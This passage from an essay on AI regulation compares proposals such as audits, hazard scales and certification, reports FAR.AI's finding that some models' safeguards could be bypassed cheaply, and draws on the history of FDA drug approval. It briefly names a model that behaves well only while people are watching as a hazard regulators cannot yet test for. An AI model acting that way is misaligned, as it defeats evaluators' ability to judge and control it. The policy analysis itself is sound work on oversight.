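| Amodei's speed limit | None directly, but it gives evaluators more time | A measure of when a model is much stronger | Few by itself |
| Common hazard scale | Hazards and controls, part of an acceptance criterion | The scale itself is the standard | More detailed levels after each incident |
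| Graded independent audits | Independent finding | None for checking a company's claims, some for judging its model | Audit methods and evidence of weak safeguards |
| Stoica's AI safety management system | Correction, and an undefined baseline | None for monitoring | Incident records that others could turn into rules |

The proposals that could start soonest mostly produce information, which someone else must have the authority to turn into rules. Monitoring can show that a safeguard fails, and an audit can identify the cause, but neither requires a competitor with the same weakness to fix it. Full certification would require this, but it needs the most preparation.

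*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows one way to shorten the preparation. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300. FAR.AI then published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

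A regulator could adopt such a standard without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, and the companies that failed could hardly call it impossible to meet. But a standard based on the best current practice can only raise the weakest companies to the level of the strongest, which may still be too low. And the results show only that two models resisted one team's attacks.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports a similar sequence, in which governments first require safeguards that most experts already accept, then strengthen the rules as they learn more. It recommends enabling public institutions to evaluate models before release and placing security duties on the services that host models, the businesses that build products on them and the users. These duties would extend regulation towards the people who operate AI, as aviation rules cover airlines and pilots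 as well as manufacturers, but the paper does not propose licensing AI operators.

Salvador introduces the case for certification with the history of drug approval, which suggests that a regulator can have the power to refuse approval before its standards are complete. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse and no role in testing whether drugs worked. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used this limited power to reject thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. In 1962 Congress also required clinical trials of effectiveness.

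In 1938, the FDA could rely on chemists' existing methods of testing a medicine for poison, which the company had failed to use. An AI agency would have reliable tests for only some hazards. If a test network had a hidden route to the internet, for example, the agency could refuse permission with confidence. For other hazards, such as a model that behaves well only while people are watching, it would have to refuse or approve without a reliable test.
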